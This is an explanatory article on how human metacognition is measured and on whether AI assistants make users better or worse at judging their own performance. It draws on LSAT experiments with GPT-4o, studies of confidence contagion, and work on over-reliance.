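# Whether AI assistants can improve their users' metacognition, and the evidence on over-reliance and skill loss

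## What metacognition is and how it is measured

Metacognition is a person's monitoring and control of their own thinking. People use it when they feel a name is on the tip of their tongue, doubt a sum they just did, or decide they don't understand a contract well enough and call a lawyer. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, at first mainly in children's memory and students' learning, and later in experiments on perception and decision-making.

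Many people now do part of their thinking with an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT that answers questions, explains and drafts in ordinary language. Working with one might show people gaps in their knowledge or skills that they had not noticed. It might also hide those gaps behind fluent answers, so that they never find out what they could not have done alone. To tell which of these happens, one has to know which aspect of metacognition a study measured, because a change that improves one aspect can leave another the same.

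### Monitoring and control

The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term "metacognition" in the 1970s for people's knowledge of their own mental processes and their use of that knowledge. His everyday examples included noticing that one thing is harder to learn than another, or sensing that a claim needs a second look before accepting it. Researchers still distinguish lasting metacognitive knowledge from passing metacognitive experience. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering large language models (the technology behind AI assistants), begins with metacognition in humans. It describes metacognitive knowledge as awareness of one's own capabilities and habits of thought, and metacognitive experience as the states that arise during a task, such as a feeling of knowing or a degree of confidence.

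Most later work builds on *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides thinking into two levels. At the object level a person remembers, reads or calculates, and the meta-level holds a model of that activity. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops an activity. For example, readers are monitoring when they realise at the end of a page that they have taken nothing in, and they exercise control when they go back to reread it.

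Nelson and Narens's running example is a student revising for an exam. The student decides how well they must learn each item to remember it in the exam, studies it, judges how well they have learned it, and then either keeps studying it or moves to the next. The judgement is monitoring and the decision about study time is control, so a student who misjudges how well they have learned an item will spend too much or too little time on it. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which they asked people to study each item until they were sure they would recall all of them, and these people later recalled 49%.

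They thought one cause was that people judge their learning while the material is still in short-term memory, which is a poor guide to what they will remember next week. Their early results suggested that judgements made after a delay were more accurate. An assistant's answer could mislead readers in much the same way if it is still on the screen when they judge whether they have understood it, but this is an analogy and needs its own evidence.

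Nelson and Narens also set out how researchers should treat people's reports about their own minds. They compared introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers assumed that the telescope showed the sky as it was, whereas a student of optics examines the telescope itself to find out where it is accurate and where it distorts. Metacognition researchers test introspection in the same way, by asking people how sure they are and then checking whether their confidence matches their performance.

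### Scoring people's judgements of themselves

The quickest check compares the score a person thinks they got on a test with their actual score. If someone guesses that they got 16 of 20 questions right but got 12, they overestimated by 4. This method is common, but Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that it provides little information. A large gap may mean that the person cannot tell their good answers from their bad ones, or equally that they can but dislike giving themselves a low mark. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher has to collect a confidence rating after every answer.

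Researchers use confidence ratings to measure calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. For a person taking a test, researchers group the answers by confidence rating and compare each group's rating with the percentage of its answers that are right. A rougher method compares average confidence with overall accuracy. By these measures, people are usually overconfident.

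The Brier score combines several qualities in one figure. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, regardless of how many answers are right.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of how confident they are overall. A standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, which comes from signal detection theory. Researchers choose a threshold, count every rating above it as high confidence, and plot the share of right answers rated high against the share of wrong answers rated high. Repeating this for each threshold on the scale traces the curve. The area under it equals the probability that a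 randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose that someone answers five questions and rates their confidence in each:

| Answer | Confidence | Squared error | Confidence lowered by 10 points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
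| Right | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Right | 60% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 70% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Wrong | 50% | 0.25 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average | 70% | 0.19 | 60% | 0.18 |

On the original ratings, this person's average confidence is 70% and their accuracy is 60%, so they are overconfident by 10 points. The Brier score is 0.19. To calculate the AUC, we pair each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones, which makes six pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in every pair except the one where the right answer is rated 60% and the wrong one 70%. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

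Now lower every rating by 10 points. Average confidence falls to 60% and matches accuracy exactly, while the Brier score improves slightly, to 0.18. The AUC stays at 5/6, because the order of the ratings has not changed. The person's calibration has improved, at least on the rough version that uses averages, and their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones is what it was before. (Five answers are too few for the stricter version, which needs many answers at each level of confidence.)

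A person can also be well calibrated without being able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who is right 60% of the time and says "60%" after every answer has perfect calibration but an AUC of 0.5. Fleming and Lau give the reverse case, a person who is right 60% of the time and rates every right answer at 90% and every wrong one at 80%. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they are so overconfident that the person's Brier score is 0.26, worse than if they had said 50% every time.

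Calibration and sensitivity both matter for control. If the person in the table rechecks every answer they rate below 65%, the original ratings lead them to recheck two answers and find one of their two errors. With the lowered ratings, they recheck three and find both, although their sensitivity is the same. But if they have time to recheck only the two answers they are least certain of, calibration makes no difference, and they find both errors only if those are the answers they rated lowest. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, make a similar point about the confidence scores a language model gives its users. Poor calibration leads people to misread the score, and a score with zero sensitivity carries no information.

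### Sensitivity and task performance

An AUC means little without the score on the task itself, because the same person, with the same capacity for self-scrutiny, will tend to get a higher AUC on an easy test than on a hard one. Someone who guesses blindly between two options gets about half the answers right, but only by luck, so no amount of self-knowledge could help them tell which ones. As they learn the task, they gain information that bears on both the answer and how confident they should be in it.

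Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, measured the size of this dependence. Across three large existing datasets with about 970 participants in total, AUC was on average more than two standard deviations higher in the easiest conditions than in the hardest. This is a very large effect for psychology, and it came from the material's difficulty alone.

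Psychologists therefore try to correct for performance. Signal detection theory provides a measure of how well a person does the task, d′ ("d prime"). The confidence ratings are used to calculate meta-d′, the d′ that a person with perfect insight would need to produce those ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence ratings reflect all the information used in their answers, and a ratio of 0.7 means that they reflect 70% of it. Rahnev found that the ratio removes most of the dependence on difficulty but slightly overcorrects. The ratio suits tasks with two possible answers, unlike most work with an assistant. When the same people were tested again on another day, their ratios agreed only weakly with their earlier ones, even with 400 answers.

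AUC is steadier but not flawless. In theory, a general tendency to give high or low ratings does not affect it, as the table shows. But when Rahnev recoded people's ratings to push them towards one end of the scale, their AUC moved by about half a standard deviation, presumably because different degrees of confidence get the same rating on a scale with few steps. Scores are also less reliable when people answer fewer questions. With 50 answers per person, scores from the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions agreed poorly (an average correlation of 0.42 across 17 measures); with 100 answers, the correlation was 0.86. Rahnev advises at least 100 answers per person for any study that compares individuals. Studies that average over large groups can use fewer.

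This matters for experiments with assistants, because an assistant usually changes how many answers are right, and that change alone could shift AUC between people with and without one. AUC rises when a test gets easier, but it may not rise when an assistant supplies the answers, because they may be right for reasons the user never saw. The extra accuracy then gives the user no extra information about which answers to trust.

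### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known claim about how people misjudge themselves is the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people least skilled at a task overestimate themselves the most. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described it in *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), after testing people on humour, grammar and logic. The lowest-scoring quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but estimated that they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning explained this by a "dual burden". For example, writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as recognising one, so people who lack that knowledge make mistakes and cannot see them.

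The raw scores are less dramatic. Fortune (2023) reported that on the logic test, the bottom quarter got 10 of 20 questions right and the top quarter got 17. Both groups guessed that they had got about 14, an overestimate for the bottom quarter and an underestimate for the top.

Critics have argued ever since that statistical effects can produce this pattern without any difference in self-insight. One such effect is regression to the mean. A test score is partly luck, and the bottom quarter includes many people who were unlucky that day. Their estimates do not reflect the bad luck, so they look inflated. Another is that people generally have only a vague idea of their score and default to a flattering guess, which is furthest from the truth for those who did worst. A third is that the scale has limits. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*,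 note that a student who usually scores 95 out of 100 has plenty of room to guess too low and hardly any to guess too high, while the reverse is true for a student near the bottom.

Magnus and Peresetsky modelled the exam predictions of 665 students in Moscow as the true grade plus random error, kept within the limits of the scale, and obtained the Dunning-Kruger shape. They conclude that the effect needs no psychological explanation, but their evidence does not fully support this. With the random error that best fit the data (about 13 points), the model matched weak students' predictions closely and strong students' predictions less well. They had to raise the error to about 30 points to match the whole curve.

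McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) ran a better test, reported in *Skill and self-knowledge*, and fixed their method and analysis in advance. They first measured the skill of 151 students and graduates on 48 visual reasoning puzzles. The participants then answered 90 more puzzles, rating their confidence after each answer, and at the end estimated their overall score and rank. Using separate puzzles to measure skill and the error in self-estimation minimises regression to the mean. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, which is the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

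Their confidence ratings, however, did not fit the dual-burden account. Poor performers had lower metacognitive sensitivity, as anyone with less information must, but their metacognitive efficiency was no lower than good performers', and they were less confident. McIntosh and colleagues found that differences in task performance accounted for the classic effect, while metacognitive differences worked weakly in the opposite direction. They conclude that the effect "tells us nothing much about metacognition".

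The effect still has defenders. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites two of Kruger and Dunning's original four studies, along with later work, as evidence that regression to the mean doesn't fully explain the effect. The puzzle experiment supports that point, but it undermines the explanation that weak performers are especially blind to their own failings, at least for university-educated people solving one kind of puzzle. The fair reading is that weak performers do tend to overestimate their scores, but that this is poor evidence of any special blindness.

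If the spread of scores produces the pattern, then anything that narrows the spread will flatten it, including an AI assistant that lifts weak users close to strong ones. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, found a flatter pattern when people solved law-school admission problems with ChatGPT. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, treats this as a sign that AI restructures the relation between performance and self-assessment. That may be right, but some flattening would follow from more even scores alone.

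### What an assistant's user has to judge

Someone who works alone has only their own performance to assess, but someone who works with an assistant can assess how good the joint result is, whether the assistant's answer is correct, and how well they would have done without it. They can judge one of these accurately and still misjudge the others. For example, suppose a student does ten statistics problems with an assistant. The assistant gets seven right and the student corrects one of its mistakes, so the work they hand in has eight right answers. Alone, the student would have got four right. If the student estimates eight for the joint work, seven for the assistant and seven for themselves alone, the first two estimates are correct, but the third is three too high.

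Each judgement also needs its own test. A researcher can check the student's belief about the joint result by marking the finished work, and their belief about the assistant by marking its answers before the student changes them. Checking the student's view of their own ability requires testing them without the assistant. If researchers ask "how many did you get right?" at the end of an assisted session, they are measuring the judgement of the joint result, and a large overestimate there does not show that people overestimate what they can do alone.

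The judgements also inform different decisions. People use their judgement of the joint result to decide whether to go over the work again before handing it in. They use their judgement of the assistant's answer to decide whether to accept it, and one mistake here is over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong answer. They use their judgement of their own ability to decide whether to practise, and overestimating it can leave them unprepared for an exam.

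Deciding whether to follow an assistant's answer involves metacognition, because users have to weigh the assistant's reliability against their own, and for that they need to know how likely they are to be right themselves. Judging the answer alone is not strictly metacognition, since users are then assessing thinking that isn't their own, as they would with a colleague's answer.

Judging one's own unaided ability is probably the hardest of these tasks. Nelson and Narens distinguish confidence in an answer already given from a prediction of later performance. A student who has only ever done statistics with an assistant must predict how they would do without one, which they have never tried. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes this as an added burden on learners, who must judge both whether the help gets the task done and whether it leaves them able to do the task alone. It notes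 that learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support they won't have in the test.

Koch hypothesizes that this happens because assistance improves people's visible output much faster than their understanding, and they update their view of themselves from the output. Koch expects the error to be smaller among people who have some independent sign of their competence, such as expertise in the field or outside feedback. The paper reviews other people's studies and presents this explanation as a working model, without an experiment of its own.

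### What would count as an improvement

The claim that an assistant "improves" its users' metacognition can also mean several things. The weakest version is that people judge their own performance more accurately while using the assistant. For example, it might display a note after each problem: "You have got four of the last ten questions like this one wrong." A user who reads the note and becomes less confident is better calibrated. Without the note, they may be as overconfident as before.

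A more ambitious claim is that some of the benefit remains once the assistant is gone. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson distinguished effects *with* a technology, which people achieve while using it, from effects *of* it, which persist when they work without it. They argued that both depend on how mindfully the person engages in the partnership. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a metronome. Playing the piano more rhythmically while it ticks is a different achievement from having a better sense of rhythm after practising with it. To show a lasting effect on metacognition, a study has to remove the assistant and then compare people's confidence with their unaided performance, which measures how well they know what they can do themselves.

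The boldest claim is that the improvement carries over to other tasks, so that someone who learned from an assistant to doubt their first answers in algebra also becomes a better judge of their answers in history. Whether this can happen depends on whether metacognition is one general ability or several separate ones, which Liu and colleagues list as an open question for both people and machines. The evidence is easy to misread because measured sensitivity can depend on performance, just as AUC depends on difficulty. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* warns that people's sensitivity on two tasks can appear correlated merely because their performance on those tasks is correlated. A study that found better self-judgement in history after training in algebra would therefore have to show that its participants had not simply got better at history.

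## How well people judge their own performance when an assistant helps

The most detailed evidence comes from the experiments with law-school admission problems mentioned above. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) found that people scored higher with ChatGPT but overestimated their scores. The data indicate that people overestimate their scores about as much without an assistant. Press coverage of the study, which a journal published in 2026, nevertheless presented it as evidence that AI makes people overconfident. HIIT, a Finnish research institute, made the same claim in the title of its news item, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

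### Two experiments with GPT-4o

In Study 1, 246 people in the United States each answered 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Each question had a button for copying it and appeared beside a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. People had to send the assistant at least one message per question, with no upper limit. After each answer they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had solved correctly using the AI.

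People who answered the questions with GPT-4o's help scored 12.98 on average, but their average estimate of their own score was 16.50, about 3.5 points too high. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who answered the same questions without an assistant averaged 9.45. GPT-4o averaged 13.65 over 100 runs by itself, so people with the assistant did better than people alone but slightly worse than the assistant alone.

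Participants' confidence in an answer only weakly predicted whether it was right. Confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, and the mean AUC was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 of the 246 people, confidence predicted no better than chance. Those 36 were not necessarily worse at monitoring than the others, because 20 answers are far too few to measure one person's AUC. With 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones, luck would put nearly one person in five below 0.5 even if everyone's true AUC were 0.62.

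Study 2 added an unaided group of its own. It also promised a bonus of 50 pence for an accurate estimate, in case the people in Study 1 had simply not bothered to think about how they were doing. (Everyone got the bonus in the end.) The results looked like this:

| | Study 1, with GPT-4o | Study 2, with GPT-4o | Study 2, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
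| Average estimate | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.52 | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence when right | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence when wrong | 77 | 83 | 73 |
| Mean AUC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

### Whether the assistant causes the overestimate

The two groups in Study 2 overestimated their performance by almost the same amount. Fernandes and colleagues note that the unaided group overestimated slightly more, but they still write that AI "leads to overestimation of performance".

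That claim rests on Study 1, which compared AI users with the earlier sample. In the statistical model that the researchers fitted to both groups, the AI users' upward bias was about twice that of the earlier sample. But the earlier sample took the test in a different study, and nobody asked them about a score achieved "using the AI", so a randomised comparison is better evidence. RealKM Magazine's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) reports the researchers' reply to doubts about the Study 1 sample, which is that the randomised Study 2 still found robust overestimation. However, Study 2 found overestimation in both of its groups.

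Uneven exclusions also weaken the randomised comparison. Each group started with 250 people, but the researchers dropped 43 from the unaided group and only 5 from the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly. If hurried people judge their own performance differently from careful ones, the exclusions will have shifted the comparison, though it is hard to say in which direction.

By one measure, the share of their own errors that people expected, the AI users judged themselves less accurately than the unaided group. The AI users got 6.7 questions wrong on average, while their estimates implied 2.9 errors, or 43% of the actual number. The unaided group got 10.3 wrong, while their estimates implied 6.4, or 62%. This measure matters because a person deciding whether to go over their work again needs to know how many mistakes are left in it.

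The AUCs in Study 2 support the same conclusion. Accuracy was 49% without the assistant and 67% with it, but AUC was almost the same, as one would expect if the extra right answers came from the assistant.

### An error about the assistant

In Study 1, people also estimated what GPT-4o would have scored by itself and what they would have scored without it. On average, they guessed 17.74 out of 20 for GPT-4o, which was about 4 points too high. These guesses vary too widely for a 20-question test, so a few people must have entered impossible numbers above 20. In the two score groups with no sign of this, the average guesses were 17.7 and 18.0. People guessed an average of 11.61 for themselves. The researchers didn't test them without the assistant, but if they were like the earlier sample, this was about 2 points too high.

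People therefore placed the joint score much closer to what they thought the assistant could do than to what they thought they could do alone. Most of their 3.5-point error about the joint work may come from misjudging GPT-4o. This fits UC Irvine's (2025) report that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. It also fits *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), which found that people accurately predicted how long they would take alone but underestimated how long they would take with an AI.

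Overrating GPT-4o does harm, even though it is not strictly a failure of metacognition, because people will hand in work with more mistakes than they expect.

 

### The missing Dunning-Kruger pattern

Fernandes and colleagues also concluded from their statistical model that the Dunning-Kruger effect vanished among the AI users. The model gives each person a skill level θ and predicts that they will answer a proportion Φ(θ) of the questions correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. It predicts that they will estimate this proportion as Φ((θ + b)/σ), where b is the group's bias, which raises everyone's estimate, and σ is the group's noise. If σ is above 1, estimates vary less than skill does, so weak performers overestimate a lot and strong performers overestimate little or underestimate. If σ is 1, estimates differ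 from performance only because of the bias.

The researchers' fitted values imply the following estimates for a weaker person who gets 6.2 questions right and a stronger one who gets 13.8:

| Group | b | σ | Weaker person's estimate | Stronger person's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sample, alone | 0.23 | 1.78 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| Study 1, with GPT-4o | 0.45 | 1.01 | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| Study 2, alone | 0.75 | 1.53 | 11.3 | 15.9 |
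| Study 2, with GPT-4o | 0.63 | 1.13 | 10.9 | 16.8 |

The contrast is clear in Study 1 but much weaker in Study 2, where the uncertainty ranges for the two values of σ overlap.

The raw scores also show unequal errors. In Study 1, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. The lowest-scoring group also overestimated more in Study 2, though the difference was smaller with the assistant than without. These results differ from Dolan's (2025) report, in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts.

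A more basic problem is that the AI users' scores may be a poor measure of their skill. In Study 1, 136 people beat GPT-4o's average of 13.65, all with scores of 14, 15 or 16. Someone who copied all of the assistant's answers would often score that high, because GPT-4o's own score varies a little from run to run. Copying was common, with 59% of people describing heavy reliance on the assistant, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. The differences between "strong" and "weak" users would then mostly come from random variation in the assistant's answers, which nobody could be expected to notice. Fernandes and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the assistant may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how they did.

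### Technical knowledge of AI

People who said they knew more about how AI works overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2, so self-reported knowledge accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Two other parts of the questionnaire, on evaluating AI critically and using it in practice, were linked to overestimation more weakly or not at all. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told HIIT that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the correlation is small and doesn't establish that one causes the other.

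The questionnaire asked people to rate their own knowledge. Those who rate themselves generously on one subject may well do so on another, and this alone could produce the correlation. The unaided group in Study 2 never filled in the questionnaire, so we can't tell from the data whether the link exists without an assistant. A result in *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) suggests that it might. Participants predicted strangers' incomes, at first without any AI, and those with higher AI literacy rated their own performance higher even in that first part.

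### Forced prompts and a better model

People ordinarily choose when to consult an assistant, and that choice is an act of metacognitive control. Someone who is sure of an answer may not bother. Fernandes and colleagues removed the choice by requiring participants to prompt GPT-4o for every question. Participants therefore saw its answer even when they could have solved the problem themselves, which probably encouraged copying. It is unknown whether the requirement made their estimates of their own performance better or worse, because no group was free to ignore the assistant.

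According to HIIT, most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. The 11,944 prompts average 2.4 per question, so a minority must have sent many more. About three-quarters of the prompts were copies or near-copies of the question. Welsch thinks a longer exchange might give people more clues about whether the answer is right, which is plausible, but neither study tested it.

The model's error rate matters more. GPT-4o got about a third of the questions wrong. If an assistant got 19 of the 20 right and people copied its answers, they would score about 19 and could overestimate their score by only about one point, since the maximum is 20. If they still guessed 17, they would be underestimating. Assistants in use at the end of 2026 are much better at such problems than GPT-4o was, so the same experiment would probably now find a far smaller overestimate, or an underestimate, even if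 people were no better at spotting wrong answers. However, people also give better assistants harder work, where the error rate may be as high as GPT-4o's was on these questions.

People's confidence can rise a long way while their accuracy falls. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* described a study by researchers in France and Italy in which accuracy fell from 27% to 9% when AI advice was available, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%. With accuracy that low, the advice must have been wrong on most of the questions, which is unlike everyday use of a good assistant.

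### Fluent answers

One proposed explanation is that people take a clear, well-written answer as a sign that they understand the problem themselves. Dolan links this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something. Struggling with a puzzle is normally part of how people notice that they might be wrong, and an instant explanation spares them that struggle.

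*Overconfidence without Understanding* describes an experiment in which 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. Students who first got explanations from a custom version of ChatGPT overestimated their ability more. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared a standard chatbot with three designs meant to make people think harder. Among their 85 participants, the standard chatbot produced a strong sense of understanding but the least measured learning.

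Web search can have a similar effect. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, people who used Google to answer ten general-knowledge questions were afterwards more confident in their own memory than people who answered unaided.

But fluency can explain only a small part of the overestimate in the LSAT experiments. Before Study 1 began, people predicted getting 15.96 questions right with the AI. This was already 3 points above what they went on to score, so only half a point of the overestimate appeared during the test. They may have formed this expectation from fluent answers they had read earlier, or from advertising and the news.

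### Confidence that spreads from the assistant

An assistant's confidence can also affect how confident its users are. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, gave 270 people eight facts about a person, such as their age, education and occupation, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 more alone. The system was a conventional statistical model that gave a prediction and its confidence as a percentage. It was right in 80% of the cases, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants working alone were right 64% of the time.

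In the middle stage, people gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the system's. Their average confidence still moved towards 80.4%, and it remained closer to that figure in the last stage, when they no longer had the system. The shifts were modest, at about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. Because people answered first, they can't have been copying the system's confidence case by case. They seem to have picked up a general level of confidence and applied it to later cases. It made no clear difference whether the system advised them, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched.

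For most people this made calibration worse. Of the 270, 201 were overconfident but less confident than the system, so moving towards its level of confidence took them further from their own accuracy. The system was right 80% of the time, but they took on its confidence without becoming as accurate. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the system, so moving towards its level improved their calibration. Li and colleagues suggest that a less confident system could be used deliberately to lower overconfident people's confidence.

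Half of the participants learned after each case whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less toward the system's than that of the other participants, and by the last stage it was no longer reliably closer to the system's than at the start. This is probably because feedback is a better guide to people's own accuracy than the system's confidence is.

The experiment had no group that judged all 120 cases without the system. Most people started out less confident than the system, so if confidence grows with practice alone, the result would look much the same. Li and colleagues point out that some of the most confident people became less confident, but regression to the mean would also produce that. It is plausible that confidence spreads from the system to its users, and similar experiments with pairs of people support this, but this experiment alone doesn't prove it.

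People can reasonably adopt an AI system's confidence as their own when they are judging the joint result. When the system acted as an adviser, people's average confidence in their final decision was typically within 3 points of the system's, compared with 8 points for their first answer. Someone who adopts the advice of a system that is right 80% of the time is justified in being about 80% confident.

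In a study by Cau and Spano, 159 participants first predicted 20 incomes alone and learned whether they were overconfident, as most people are at this task. They then predicted 20 more, either alone or with AI help. Knowing that they had been overconfident did not make people better calibrated when they continued alone. The group that answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise did become better calibrated, but only because they went along with the AI's answers and confidence, often without weighing them critically. They would probably have lost this benefit with a badly calibrated AI, and there is no sign that they learned anything about their own abilities.

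### Evidence against general overconfidence

Other experiments have found that an assistant can make people less confident than they should be. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) had people make diagnostic decisions with different kinds of AI support. Memory support helps people remember the information in a case, and judgement support helps them decide what it means. People with judgement support alone became overconfident, while those with both kinds became underconfident. People with no support were the best calibrated.

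This experiment provides stronger evidence than the LSAT experiments that assistance itself disturbs calibration, because the unaided group judged its own performance more accurately. It also counts against the idea that assistance always inflates confidence. The aided group may have been underconfident because people who hand over both the remembering and the judging know how little they did and give themselves too little credit for a good result, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

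The evidence is also mixed on how people judge what they could do alone. *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* (Ballotti, 2026), a doctoral thesis at East Texas A&M University, tested whether students would mistake the AI's success for their own. Students watched a statistics lecture and then did practice problems. Some had an AI throughout, some got it only after a delay, and some had none. All of them then predicted how well they would do on a test without help, and took it.

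The students with constant access predicted lower scores than those with no AI, which is the opposite of what earlier research on hints had suggested. Students with delayed access did not differ reliably from those with none. The students with constant access seem to have realised that they could not count on doing as well alone. They were right to be cautious, because practising with the AI also lowered test results. But this doesn't make them better calibrated, because a student whose prediction and score both fall by 5 points is as far off as before.

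Study 1 of the LSAT experiments is consistent with this. People estimated how many questions they could solve without the AI, and their average estimate barely changed, from 11.64 before the test to 11.61 after getting help on 20 problems. PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* describes research in which people who had read up on a topic with a language model felt they had learned less than people who had used web search.

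These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that chatbot explanations strengthen the illusion of understanding. The type of question may matter, since "Do you understand this?" leads people to think about the explanation they have just read, while "How would you do in a test without help?" reminds them that the help will be gone. Researchers have not yet asked the same people both questions in an experiment to see whether the answers differ.

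### Koch's decoupling model

Koch tries to fit such findings into one account, which he calls AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling. Without tools, the quality of people's work is a fair guide to their understanding, and so to how confident they should be. With an assistant, Koch argues, four things that used to move together can separate: output, understanding, calibration and self-assessment. Decoupling occurs when three conditions hold:

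1. Output improves much more than understanding does.
2. People's assessment of themselves rises about as much as their output.
3. Calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

Study 2 of the LSAT experiments seems to fit, since the AI users scored 3.6 points higher than the unaided group and their estimates were 3.5 points higher. But they were estimating how many questions they had solved *using the AI*, so their estimates should have risen by as much as their scores. The rise would be a mistake only if people's opinion of their own unaided ability rose in the same way. Koch also says the study shows that the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI, which is true only of the comparison with the earlier sample.

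The second condition is the easiest to refute. If people produce better work with an assistant but don't expect to do any better alone, they are not judging themselves by their output. The steady estimates in Study 1 and the lower predictions in Ballotti's experiment both count against it. Koch could reply that the model applies only to people who draw their confidence from fluent output, and that these people judged themselves on other grounds. Testing that reply would require measuring where people's confidence comes from before seeing whether it is accurate, because otherwise any result could be made to fit the model.

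The third condition is harder to test because it holds unless calibration improves. Cau and Spano found an improvement, which would count against the condition if calibration refers to confidence in the joint answer. But Koch means the match between confidence and a person's actual competence, which Cau and Spano's experiment did not measure once the AI was helping.

Koch also offers three predictions. The first, that AI will often increase output more than calibration, is too loose to test as stated, because "often" allows for exceptions and there is no common scale for comparing the two gains. The second is more useful. Koch predicts that explanations which are merely fluent will raise confidence more than calibration, while explanations that show users where their reasoning differs from the model's will improve calibration. An experiment could compare the two kinds of explanation, and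 the prediction would be wrong if they had the same effect on calibration.

The third prediction is that assistants built only to get a task done will improve immediate performance more than assistants that leave the reasoning to the user, but their users will do worse when they work alone. The prediction would be wrong if people who were given answers did just as well on a later unaided test as people who had to work them out.

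## Over-reliance and under-reliance on an assistant's answers

People who misjudge an assistant's accuracy, as most did in the LSAT experiments, can over-rely on it by accepting a wrong answer, or under-rely on it by rejecting a correct answer when their own is wrong. Anyone who copied all of GPT-4o's answers in those experiments over-relied on about a third of the questions. A doctor who dismisses an AI system's correct diagnosis in favour of their own wrong one is under-relying.

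Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what someone does with a particular answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which researchers can observe, from trust, which is an attitude. A tired lawyer may distrust an assistant and still paste in its false citation. Frequent use is also different from over-reliance, since a programmer who consults an assistant all day but tests every line may never accept a mistake. Dependence here means being unable to manage without the assistant, and people can depend completely on an assistant that is always right without ever over-relying on it.

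Researchers often measure over-reliance and under-reliance by having people answer a question alone, then showing them the AI's answer and letting them change their own. If people see the AI's answer straight away, researchers can still count how often they accept a wrong answer, but can't tell what they would have answered without the AI.

### What good choices are worth

Suppose someone makes 100 decisions, each with two options. The assistant is right on 80, and the person alone would be right on 70. If their errors are independent, both are right on 56 (80% of 70), only the assistant is right on 24, only the person is right on 14, and neither is right on 6. The second column of figures shows the same person with an assistant that is right on 98.

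| | Assistant right on 80 | Assistant right on 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 68.6 |
| Only the assistant right | 24 | 29.4 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 1.4 |
| Neither right | 6 | 0.6 |
| Score if the person never follows the assistant | 70 | 70 |
| Score if they toss a coin whenever they disagree | 75 | 84 |
| Score if they always follow the assistant | 80 | 98 |
| Score if they always choose correctly between the two | 94 | 99.4 |

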